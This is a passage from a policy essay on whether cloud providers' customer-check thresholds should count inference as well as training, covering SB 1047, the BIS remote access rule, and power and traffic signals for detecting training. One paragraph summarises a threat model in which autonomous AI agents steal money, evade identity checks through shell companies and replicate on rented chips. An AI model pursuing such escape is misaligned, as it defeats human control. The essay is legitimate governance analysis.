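Counting all use also reduces customers' privacy. The count itself reveals little about each customer, but those who pass the threshold then have to answer questions about owners, money and plans. Many more companies that have never trained a model would face these questions. Lu also acknowledges that the less information regulators receive, the less useful the scheme may be. She writes that policymakers have to weigh what is easy to measure against what tracks the danger. A bill for 10,000 chips, for example, is easy to report but gives almost no indication of why the customer wanted them.

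### How running a finished model could be dangerous

Ease of measurement, the flexibility of chips and privacy are reasons to accept total accelerator use as a proxy for training, but they don't justify scrutinizing inference for its own sake. That would require showing that a customer can do serious harm by running an existing model, and that the harm grows with the amount of compute.

Extra computation can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. One way is to let the model try repeatedly and keep the best result. If a model solves a programming problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. If a program can test the solutions, it can pick out a correct one. Another way is to let the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so that it can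 break the problem into steps and correct mistakes. Developers train some models specifically to use this extra time well.

Ord first examined what this means for regulation in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published that February. He offered a rough formula that converts inference into the training compute it could replace, counting both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

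effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). A government that looked only at training would place the first model far below a threshold of 10²⁶ and the second well above it.

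In the more cautious October version of the argument, Ord writes that ten times more inference can help as much as three to ten times more pre-training, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Over four orders of magnitude, the low end of that range multiplies effective training compute by about 80 and the high end by 10,000, so the example model could end up on either side of 10²⁶ even if its gains never leveled off. Developers keep extending the point at which gains level off. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are greatest for work with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and for problems that take people a long time.

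Inference compute also determines how many copies of a model can work at once. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and running programs. Each agent needs chips to generate tokens and memory to store what it has read and written. A fleet of 1,000 H100s fills 125 servers, each with 640 gigabytes of memory. A model of 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes on each server. If each agent's history needs 10 gigabytes, the remaining 440 gigabytes hold 44 agents per server, or 5,500 across the fleet. At 10% utilisation, the fleet could write about 490,000 tokens a second, or about 90 per agent, which is far faster than a person types.

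Cloud customers can use their chips to run more AI agents or to improve each agent's performance by letting it think for longer. Ord calculates that if every task takes 100 times as much inference, a given stock of chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A customer with 1,000 chips can run 5,500 ordinary agents or 55 more capable ones that think for 100 times as long. Total compute therefore limits the combination of number and performance, which is the best reason for including inference in the count.

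Estimates of how many agents existing hardware could support are large and uncertain. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. The article also considers a figure of 7 million, which Epoch AI, its publisher, compared with a world workforce about a hundred times larger. In an estimate listed a year later in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li used the supply of fast memory to estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models.

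These figures make it plausible that a single cloud customer could, without training a model, use as many AI agents as a large company has employees for a task such as searching for software flaws or running frauds. But the figures describe how many agents the hardware of a whole company or the whole world could run. They don't show that anyone will use thousands of agents to do harm, and they don't measure how well the agents would do the work.

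*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), published by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, considers an extreme case. Agents that no person controls earn or steal money and use it to obtain chips to run more copies of themselves. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large. They thought the agents could probably get past basic KYC checks with shell companies, or avoid cloud providers by buying gaming GPUs. The analysis is hypothetical and gives limited support to counting all accelerator use. Requiring evidence of real owners above a certain volume of use would be harder to get past than a form asking for a name and a payment card, but the threshold would have to be low enough to matter while the population was still small.

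### Small jobs, model companies and open weights

Critics of counting inference can reply that most harmful uses of a model take very little compute. The table gives rough figures for a 100-billion-parameter model running on H100s at 10% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the cost of processing the input.

| Job | Tokens written | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard question, with 10,000 times the compute of a 2,000-token answer | 20 million | 11 | $22 |
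| The same question with 100,000 times the compute | 200 million | 110 | $220 |
| One million fraudulent emails of 500 tokens each | 500 million | 280 | $560 |
| 5,500 agents working for 90 days | 3.8 trillion | 2.2 million | $4.3 million |
| For comparison: training with 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation | – | 70 million | $140 million |

The first three jobs would not come near any plausible tier. This is awkward for the argument from performance. Ord warns that someone who needs good answers to only a few questions, for example about obtaining chemical or biological weapons, could get them from a wider range of models if extra inference makes up for less training. That is a reason to worry about the models. It doesn't help the case for counting a customer's inference, because a few questions cost tens or hundreds of dollars even with enormous amounts of computation behind each. (The benefit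 may also be smaller for such questions than for mathematics, since no program can quickly check a recipe for a pathogen.)

The argument from numbers is stronger, but it requires a much lower threshold than the training case. The 5,500 agents use only about 3% of the GPU-hours that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take. If a tier began at 70 million GPU-hours in 90 days, a customer could run almost 180,000 such agents without reaching it. To find large groups of agents, a government would have to start the tier at perhaps a thousand chips, which would also cover many ordinary businesses.

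A threshold that counts all accelerator use would also quickly become outdated. Epoch AI report that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and some from models that need less computation. To the extent that models need less computation, a customer could do the same work next year with far fewer GPU-hours, and the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch it, whereas a threshold meant to follow ever larger training runs would have to rise.

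Critics' second point is that the model company is often better placed than the cloud provider to notice harm. Many people use powerful models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model company's servers. A fraudster who does this is the model company's customer, and that company can compare the requests with the account's earlier ones, refuse to answer and close the account. If the model company rents its servers, counting all accelerator use would put it in the top tier. The cloud provider would then verify the identity of an already well-known AI company but learn nothing about the fraudster.

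Ord raises a more general objection to adding inference to training thresholds. In the version for Forethought, he observes that these thresholds were designed to regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone uses the object. A model's training compute is the same for every user, but its inference compute can vary enormously between customers.

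This objection has less force against customer checks than against rules for models. A due diligence tier applies to a customer, so two users of the same model can be in different tiers without contradiction. If two companies run the same freely available model, one on a single server and the other on 5,000, a provider can reasonably ask more of the second. Ord's distinction does show, however, that a regulator can't assume a threshold from a law about models, such as 10²⁶ operations, means the same thing when applied to a customer's total use.

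Open-weight models weaken the argument that model companies are better placed to check. Anyone can download the weights and run them on rented servers, so the developer never sees the requests, cannot suspend the user and may not know that the user exists. A user can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The same is true of a stolen model. In these cases the cloud provider is the only company that deals with the user, and the size of the rental may be its only sign of possible misuse. In an intermediate case, a hosting company runs an open-weight model and sells access through its own API. That company can read requests much as the original developer would, though it may have less experience in recognising abuse.

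Ord expects open-weight models to become somewhat less dangerous overall if good performance requires a lot of inference, because every user would have to pay for it. Someone who wants many highly capable agents would then have to rent many chips, which would show up in a count of all accelerator use. But for someone who needs only a few good answers, the expense would be trivial, and a cloud provider would see at most one server in use for a day or two.

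Even the large user could hide fairly easily, because copies of a finished model can run at several providers at once. The 5,500 agents would fit on 100 chips at each of ten providers. Ord expects KYC rules to become less effective as inference grows in importance, because many more companies can supply the chips. A total count is therefore easiest to evade for inference, the workload it adds to a training-only count.

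Counting inference can still help when a customer runs a very large group of agents on weights it controls and has not split the work among providers. That customer's bill would look much like the bill of a company that serves an open-weight chatbot to the public. Both might rent 1,000 chips and keep them busy day and night without doing any training, so the provider would have to ask what the chips were for.

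## The case for counting everything first and asking about purpose second

Under a two-step count, the provider adds up all of a customer's accelerator use, as it would under a total count. If the total passes the threshold, the provider must ask what the computation is for, and the customer's tier depends on the answer.

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 H100s at any one time and a weather institute signs a contract for 1,500. The provider asks what software will run, who will use the results and whether the institute will train any AI models. The institute names its simulation software and points to its published daily forecasts. The provider records the answer, leaves the institute in the low tier and asks again if the contract grows or the pattern of use changes. If a new company with no public product rents the same chips and declines to answer, the provider puts it in the high tier, because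 otherwise a customer with something to hide could avoid that tier by saying nothing.

This design keeps the main practical advantage of a total count, because the provider can use its billing records to decide which customers to ask, without first identifying anyone's workload. It also reduces the main drawback, since a large customer with a harmless use can explain that use and avoid the heaviest checks. Orders this large already involve negotiations, so a few more questions add little.

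Asking a developer about its workload can also reveal facts that hardware measurements would miss. A developer generating rollouts for reinforcement learning can truthfully say that its chips are running inference. But if the provider asks whether anyone will use the outputs to change a model's weights, an honest developer has to say yes.

### What the answer can change

In the simplest variant, a regulator lists the uses it considers harmless, and the provider subtracts that compute from the customer's total. Everything else counts in full, including uses the regulator never thought of.

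A regulator could instead give each kind of work a weight between 0 and 1. Bank regulators do something similar when they decide how much capital a bank needs: under the first international rules, a corporate loan counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value and a loan to a rich country's government at zero. For cloud customers, the sum might be:

counted hours = training hours + *w* × inference hours

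Weights limit how much a customer can gain by lying. Suppose a tier begins at 70 million H100-hours in 90 days, and a developer uses 86.4 million, all for training. To stay below the tier, the developer would have to misreport a share *x* of those hours as inference. If each inference hour counts with weight *w*, then 86.4 × (1 − *x* + *wx*) = 70, so *x* = 0.19 / (1 − *w*).

| Weight of inference | Share of training the developer must mislabel | Total use above which no false answer helps |
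|---|---|---|
| 0 (full exemption) | 19% | No limit |
| 0.25 | 25% | 280 million hours |
| 0.5 | 38% | 140 million hours |
| 0.75 | 76% | 93 million hours |

If inference is fully exempt, a developer of any size can avoid the tier by labeling its training as inference. Counting inference at a weight of 0.5 puts any customer that uses more than 140 million hours in the tier, whatever it says the hours were for. The drawback is that this includes chatbot companies that report their inference honestly.

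Any particular weight is also hard to justify. Ord's rough formula for converting inference into training adds orders of magnitude, so extra inference multiplies the effect of training. A weighted sum of hours can't capture this, because it counts an hour of inference the same whether the customer is running a weak model or a very strong one.

In a third variant, every customer above the threshold has to identify itself, its owners and its purpose. Only those that declare training, or that the provider suspects of it, face the heaviest duties, which might include reports to the government and continued monitoring. This moves the burden of proof from the customer to the provider. Under a list of exemptions, the customer has to show that it qualifies, so a company with an unusual scientific program that nobody at the provider understands ends up in the high tier. Under the third variant, the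 same company stays in the lower tier unless the provider finds a reason to suspect it of training. Exemptions therefore produce more false alarms, while the third variant misses more evasion.

### SB 1047's duty on cluster operators

California nearly adopted a volume trigger followed by a question about purpose. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the bill governed AI developers, but one section imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters. It defined a cluster almost exactly as Executive Order 14110 did, with the same minimum peak of 10²⁰ operations per second.

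The duties began when a customer used computing resources that "would be sufficient to train a covered model". A covered model was initially one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices, or a model that a developer made by extensively fine-tuning one. Because the resources only had to be sufficient, the operator didn't need to know what they were running. It then had to:

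- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means and source of payment, and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the cluster, with the date and time of each access;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models.

If a customer repeatedly used that much computing power, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment before each use. It also had to keep records of its actions for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

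The assessment had few consequences. An operator that expected a customer to train a covered model didn't have to report it, and had to keep records and maintain a shutdown capability whatever the assessment found. SB 1047 therefore counted compute first and asked about purpose second, but had only one tier. The attorney general could still have used the records, for example to find a developer who had trained a covered model without meeting the bill's other requirements.

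The volume trigger also had gaps. A company with 40,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 73 days at 40% utilisation. But the chips' combined peak speed would be 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 8 × 10¹⁹ on 8-bit numbers, too slow to count as a "computing cluster", so the company would have had no duties. The bill also did not specify the period for judging whether resources were sufficient. A few thousand chips serving a chatbot for several years would perform enough operations, and it is unclear whether their operator would have had to ask about them.

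The cost condition made the calculation harder. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million at 40% utilisation but only $94 million at 60%. The more efficient developer's model would fall outside the definition, even though it took the same number of operations. To apply the trigger precisely, an operator would have had to estimate how efficiently a customer would train a model, even if the customer had no plans to train one.

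The bill also did not specify how to assess intent. It required operators to consider industry best practice and federal guidance, and it capped the penalty for a first violation of the section at $50,000, a small amount compared with a $140 million contract. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. The cluster duty was not the basis for his veto. SB 53, the narrower law on frontier AI that he signed in September 2025, does not require cluster operators to check customers.

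### The remote access rule of November 2026

The federal government has since adopted a rule that does give the answer about purpose a consequence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, adds 15 CFR 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires an export licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. It doesn't create a cloud tier. The rule also treats a subsidiary as restricted if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the countries concerned.

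The rule considers capacity first and purpose second. National Law Review translates the capacity threshold into 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s. Because the threshold is measured in TPP, the permitted number of chips falls as chips get faster, and BIS does not have to choose a reference chip. Only one purpose removes the need for a licence, which is running a commercial recommender system, such as the software an online shop uses to choose what to show each visitor. For any other use, the exporter has to apply, and BIS decides case by case.

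Beginning with capacity suits the purpose of BIS's rule. An exporter who ships an advanced chip to a company in China already needs a licence, whatever the chip will run. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies getting around such restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the agency treats remote access as a "diversion pathway" that can raise the same concerns as a shipment. If renting a chip is equivalent to possessing it, there is no reason to count only training.

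BIS's summary of the rule emphasises the training of advanced models by companies in countries of concern, but the background section refers to "training or running" them and gives examples of harm that include cyber-espionage and weapons development. Running is the more immediate concern at this scale. The threshold is equivalent to about 95 servers with eight H100s each, which could run about 4,200 AI agents at once, at 44 agents per server.

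Unlike a due diligence tier, the count also seems to add customers together. WilmerHale describe it as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre. If eight unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s in the same building, the total would be 12.7 million TPP and the exporter would need a licence. A customer tier would treat each start-up as a separate, small account. The sum also includes "linked data centers", which share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for industry to raise.

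The rule might not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed the bill. A court could conclude that BIS lacked the power to regulate some of these services. Another legislature could still copy the design, because the doubt is about BIS's legal authority.

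### The word "exclusively"

The recommender exclusion is the clearest example in US law of an exemption for a named use of AI chips, and its wording is narrow. According to WilmerHale, the definition covers a tool that is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting the products, services or content a business offers its users. A system designed or used to generate new content does not qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

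An online retailer that ranks shoes for each visitor easily fits the definition. If the same system also writes a personal product description, it generates new content and falls outside the definition. A harder case is a retailer that uses a general-purpose language model to turn customer reviews into numbers that help rank the shoes. Shoppers never see any generated text, so the retailer uses the model exclusively for ranking, but the model's developer did not design it exclusively for that. The retailer qualifies if the "tool" is its whole ranking system, and probably does not if the language model counts as a separate tool. Such cases will probably become more common, because engineers increasingly build recommenders the same way they build language models.

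BIS's definition excludes a kind of system rather than a kind of computation, so training and running a retailer's recommender both seem to fall within the exclusion. An exemption for inference would instead cover running a chatbot but not training a shoe recommender. BIS's approach arguably matches the risk more closely, because a model that can only rank products is of little use for designing a weapon, however much compute went into it.

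The word "exclusively" also matters for mixed use. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia for its recommender and 50 more for a customer-service chatbot. According to WilmerHale's summary, the exception applies when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender. On a strict reading, the chatbot disqualifies the whole rental, and all 2,050 chips count. On a looser reading, only the 50 chatbot chips count, which is far below the threshold. The strict reading is easier to enforce because BIS would not have to divide the chips between uses, but it would penalise the retailer heavily for a small side project.

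BIS justifies the exclusion by stating that recommenders "do not pose the same national security threat". That is reasonable for shoe recommendations but less obviously so for social media, which BIS also gives as an example, because recommenders decide which posts people see and the rule's list of threats includes "weaponized disinformation". Heim and Egan's worry about rentals that free a customer's own chips for training also applies to recommenders. A company that moves 20,000 chips' worth of recommendation work to Malaysia frees the same amount of capacity at home. WilmerHale describes two conditions, exclusive use and reporting, but neither limits how much work the company can move.

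### Who has to verify the use

The exporter has to report a recommender arrangement, but it sells hardware and does not see what runs on it. It relies on the data centre operator, who may know little more than what the customer has declared. Information about the workload therefore passes from customer to operator to exporter before it reaches BIS, and all three have a commercial interest in describing the workload favourably.

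BIS gave exporters a strong incentive to ask data centres about their customers. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, an exporter needs information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether restricted persons own or control any of the customers. The National Law Review reports that if the data centre declines or is "unable to provide" enough information to verify compliance, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. The draft cloud rule of 2024 would also have let BIS infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance. The new presumption can apply even when the data centre's operator wants to provide the information but can't.

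That standard is hard to meet for workloads. An operator can establish who owns a customer by examining documents, but if it rents out bare-metal servers, it can't easily establish that they run only a recommender. Read literally, the presumption could make the exclusion unusable on such servers unless the customer agrees to monitoring or lets the operator run the software. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to need a better view of how customers use capacity, and warns that existing contracts may not provide it.

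In January 2026, BIS had already made certain exports to China conditional on, among other requirements, the recipient using "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties (Federal Register, 2026). Those procedures check who gets access. Applying the recommender exclusion also means determining what customers do with that access, which is harder.

### Why simulation has no exclusion

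A Chinese weather institute that rented 800 H100s in Singapore would have no exclusion to rely on, although its work is no more like a chatbot than a recommender is. This is probably because BIS regards simulation as dangerous too. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lists "exascale supercomputing", meaning machines that perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, as one way advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons. Governments use such machines to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight.

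The US controls on China had covered supercomputers since October 2022. They define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁷ operations per second) on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. The 758 H100s at the new threshold have a 64-bit peak of about 51 petaFLOP/s, about half the supercomputer threshold. An exclusion for simulation would therefore have opened a route to a kind of computing that BIS had restricted for four years.

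An exemption for simulation would also be difficult to write. A recommender has a recognisable commercial function, but simulation programs solve physical equations, and engineers can use similar fluid-dynamics software to study the airflow around an airliner or a missile. An exemption for "weather forecasting" would require someone to check what the customer was modelling.

This reasoning does not automatically apply to cloud customers in general, because BIS was trying to keep computing power from particular companies, many of which it already distrusted. If a tier is meant to find frontier AI developers, simulation is irrelevant, and a regulator can safely exempt a customer who proves that it runs only simulations.

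### Customers who build or supply models for someone else

A restricted company's use counts unless its purpose is harmless, but any other customer's use counts only if that customer trains or provides models for a restricted company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this second test as looking through the direct customer.

Without this extension, a Chinese company could pay a firm in Singapore to rent 5,000 H100s, train a model and hand over the weights. Every account at the data centre would belong to a Singaporean company. The look-through provision covers this arrangement, but only if someone asks the Singaporean firm what it is doing and for whom, so asking about purpose is the only control on these customers.

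When a company sells access to a model through an API, BIS would have to decide how much of the company's compute to attribute to each customer. Suppose a hosting company uses 5,000 H100s to serve a model to hundreds of businesses, one of which has a Chinese parent and generates a tenth of the traffic. If BIS attributed the whole fleet to that customer, the customer would be far above the threshold. If BIS attributed chips by share of traffic, the customer would have the equivalent of 500 and fall below the threshold, but with 16% of the traffic it would have 800 and exceed it. The data centre operator can't calculate the share, because only the hosting company sees the requests.

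### The older test of majority use

Before the new section, BIS already had a licence requirement for chips exported for a restricted company, which it adopted in 2023. The agency now states that the requirement can apply when such a company is the only remote user of a data centre or its "primary" one, which WilmerHale report as meaning more than half of the total compute. This test also ignores the workload, but it measures a share of the data centre and not an amount. The two can give opposite results:

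| H100s in the data centre | H100s a restricted company rents | Share | Aggregate TPP | Above 50%? | Above 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 1,500 | 800 | 53% | 12.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 12.7 million | No | Yes |

A customer's share of an operator's chips is a poor guide to what the customer can do. The operator in the first row could bring the company below 50% by installing 201 more chips for other customers, and the company would still have its 600. The share is better evidence of whom an exporter was really supplying. If one tenant uses most of a data centre, the exporter can hardly claim that it shipped the chips for somebody else.

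BIS's reading has upset the industry because it applies to past exports. The National Law Review notes that many companies believed they could lawfully rent out chips in this way, and WilmerHale reports that BIS wants violators to disclose their violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

### False answers and changing uses

A two-step count relies on customers to tell the truth, and those of most concern have the most reason to lie. But if customers must sign a declaration, one that wants to hide its plans has to lie about them rather than just say nothing. A provider can write into the contract that a false answer ends the service, and a government can punish the lie without having to prove that the computation was dangerous. US export regulations already forbid misleading BIS through a third party, so a customer who lied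 to a data centre about its recommender, knowing that the answer would go into the exporter's report, could itself break the law. Enforcing a penalty against a company in China would be difficult, though BIS could add it to the Entity List.

Providers can often check what customers say they use compute for without looking at the workload. A company that claims to serve a popular chatbot should have users, and a film studio should have films. Checking is harder when a company could plausibly be running either inference or training. A developer with a real chatbot can truthfully declare inference and add a training run to the same contract. For such customers, the provider needs technical evidence or a rule that counts mixed use as training.

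A customer's truthful answer about purpose can become false if the use later changes. SB 1047 would have made the operator repeat its assessment before each use that was large enough. Under the remote access rule, a change to a prohibited use counts as a new transfer of the chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can therefore later need a licence. The exporter has to warn the recipient of this when it supplies the chips. After that, the responsibility falls mostly on the data centre operator, who would have to notice the change and report a paying customer.

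Both methods suit uses that last for months, but work badly for a company that serves a chatbot by day and trains a model on the same chips at night. Such a company might declare a range, for example that training will take up no more than 30% of its hours in any quarter, and promise to tell the provider before it exceeds that. A range can describe mixed use honestly, but it also lets a dishonest customer train up to the limit without being questioned. On a contract for 86.4 million hours, 30% is about 26 million hours. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

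Each exemption also has to be worth the work of enforcing it. BIS wrote one for recommenders, and it already raises questions about language models inside ranking systems, rentals that combine recommendation with other work, and who can certify exclusive use. Adding weather forecasting, film rendering, drug discovery and customer-service chatbots would require a definition for each, and companies would have a reason to describe new products in terms that qualify. Reserving the heaviest duties for training requires only one definition, but the provider then needs a way to recognise training that the customer has not declared.

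## Can a provider tell training from inference and simulation?

A provider of raw servers can recognise undeclared training only from what the program does to the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated several possible signals for a related problem, in which one government checks that another is not secretly training a large model. "High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. "Low" means that the project is technically very difficult or politically intractable. The last column of the table applies to bare-metal servers.

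| Signal | Feasibility and time needed | Can the provider read it on a bare-metal server? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a job | Low, under 1 year | Yes, from the order |
| Traffic between servers | High, under 1 year | Yes, at its own network switches |
| Traffic between chips in one server | Medium, under 1 year | No |
| Power draw | Medium, under 1 year | Yes, with its own meters |
| How busy the chips are | Medium, under 1 year | Only roughly, from power draw |
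| Amount of memory in use | Not rated | No |
| Numerical precision | Low, under 1 year | No |
| Changes to weights in memory | Medium, under 3 years | No |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings, which predate the experiments of 2026. They also assumed that the opponent is a state with its own data centres. A cloud provider's task should usually be easier, because it owns the machines and most of its customers have nothing to hide.

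### Cluster size and traffic between chips

An order for 500 accelerators practically rules out a frontier training run, but a large order is much weaker evidence that a customer is planning one. Scher and Thiergart rate the number of chips low as evidence because a government could divide one large run into jobs that look small. Order size is more useful to a cloud provider because most of its customers are unrelated companies.

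The type of chip helps a provider a little in distinguishing training from inference. Amazon's Inferentia chips are designed for inference, but Scher and Thiergart cite a demonstration that the chips can also train models. They think manufacturers could make chips that are poor at training in one to four years.

The traffic between servers is more revealing. In each step of a large training run, many copies of the model process different batches of data and then have to combine their gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, every copy has to send at least 200 gigabytes per step. Scher and Thiergart put one step in the training of Meta's Llama at 6.2 seconds. At that pace, each copy would send more than 30 gigabytes a second.

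By comparison, a fleet of 1,000 H100s answering users at 490,000 tokens a second sends out only about 2 megabytes a second, at four bytes per token. Heim and colleagues also expect a training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot receives requests constantly. The provider can log the volume, timing, source and destination of traffic at its own switches, even if the customer encrypts the contents. It can't see traffic between chips inside one server, but that traffic is less useful for telling the two workloads apart, because training and inference both split a model across neighbouring chips.

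The contrast is less clear for some kinds of inference. A very large model may run on several servers, which have to exchange data for every token. Some companies process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so they have to move the stored context between them. Images and video also need far more bandwidth than text. Researchers are also developing ways to train models over slower connections, which would make training look more like inference.

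Simulation is harder to separate from training. A weather program typically divides the atmosphere into blocks and spreads them over many chips. After each time step, neighbouring blocks exchange the values along their borders, so the traffic is as regular as in a training run. A provider might notice that border values go only to neighbours, while gradients have to reach every copy of the model. But some weather programs also do calculations for the whole globe at every step, which require all the servers to exchange data. Traffic is therefore a good way to tell large-scale training from an ordinary chatbot service, but not from a large simulation.

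### Power draw over time

The cycle of computing and combining gradients also shows up in a data centre's electricity use. Chips draw more power while they compute and less while they wait for data. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, thousands of chips did this at the same time, and the data centre's power draw fluctuated by tens of megawatts. In a chatbot service, requests arrive and finish at different times, so the chips' power use should not rise and fall together.

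Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated five-minute power recordings from a data centre whose main workload was either training or inference, with some small training jobs in the background. The training cycle repeated between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and power fell by about 30% while the chips communicated. In practice the cycle speeds up and slows down, such as when chips overheat or the network is congested, so their detector follows a drifting frequency. When nobody tried to hide the training and the meter took at least two readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of the training runs and raised a false alarm on 1% of the inference recordings. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

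All of this comes from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of their model on published measurements, but they built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real service. The detector might also miss training runs with long steps, because it searches for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second, and a 6.2-second step repeats only 0.16 times a second. Communication within each step might produce a faster rhythm, but the simulation does not establish whether the detector would find it.

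Even a reliable detector of this kind would only find a regular schedule, as Kimpson and colleagues point out. Servers that only read prompts may run batches at a steady pace, and so may a company using a model to process a large archive of documents. Programs unrelated to AI can have a similar loop. A likely example is a weather program that repeatedly computes a time step and exchanges border values. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single Nvidia A100, they even found a slow rhythm caused by the card's own power management.

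Some simulations use power very differently from training. *Minos* (2026), which presents a method of classifying GPU workloads by their power use, found that the physics program LSMS left an AMD accelerator near idle most of the time, at about 170 watts, with rare bursts of very high power. LSMS uses the accelerator only to invert large matrices and runs everything else on ordinary processors. A small Llama model running inference on the same type of chip produced power spikes throughout. A provider could therefore recognise LSMS easily, but it could still mistake a simulation that runs entirely on accelerators for training.

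Power still has the advantage that a provider can measure it even on bare-metal servers. The provider can also meter each rack separately, so that other customers' power use in the building doesn't hide one customer's pattern.

### Memory, precision and changing weights

Training takes more memory than inference for the same model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the gradients and running averages of past gradients. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1.6 terabytes to train this way, compared with 200 gigabytes for the weights alone. But the provider doesn't know how large the model is, and companies that run inference fill the remaining memory with their users' conversations, so memory may be nearly full during both training and inference.

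The ratio of a chip's operations to its memory traffic could be more informative. To write one token, a chip has to read all the weights it holds, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. In training, it does many more operations for each byte it reads. However, reading a long prompt resembles training because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) calculated this ratio for 286 non-training set-ups on an Nvidia H100 and found that 101 fell within the range for training. They concluded that a classifier has to consider how readings change over time as well as their level.

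Numerical precision should help distinguish simulation from AI. Scientific programs often use 64-bit numbers, while AI programs mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Precision is less useful for distinguishing training from inference. Developers often use lower precision for inference, but some have trained large models using 8-bit numbers. Scher and Thiergart rate the signal low for this reason. On a bare-metal server, the provider can't see which number format a program uses.

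Scientists can also imitate 64-bit arithmetic on the low-precision units that chipmakers build for AI. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, so software can split it into about eight pieces of seven bits, multiply the pieces separately and add the results. One multiplication then becomes as many as 64 smaller ones, but this can still be faster on a chip with enough low-precision hardware. Some recent AI chips, such as Nvidia's B300, have far less 64-bit hardware than the H100, which gives scientists more reason to use the technique.

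Emulation would make some simulations look more like AI, since the chip would be multiplying large matrices of 8-bit numbers instead of doing 64-bit arithmetic. The effect should be greatest for programs that already spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Many weather programs are limited by memory speed and would gain little from emulation. Emulation wouldn't change the rest of a program's behaviour. If LSMS emulated its matrix inversions, for instance, the accelerator would still be idle between them. These are predictions from how the technique works, and a provider would have to record such programs to confirm them.

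The most direct sign of training is a change to the weights in memory. Monitoring for such changes would also reveal reinforcement-learning rollouts, which otherwise resemble inference, because the servers that generate them receive new weights at intervals. Scher and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone would do this monitoring. One idea is for the chip to take occasional snapshots of its memory and store a short digital fingerprint of each, so that nobody has to read the weights. But the fingerprint would also change when a chatbot stores new conversations, or when a weather simulation updates its temperatures and wind speeds, which it does at every step. The chip would need a way to identify which part of its memory holds weights, and the customer's software controls where they are stored.

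### Three experiments

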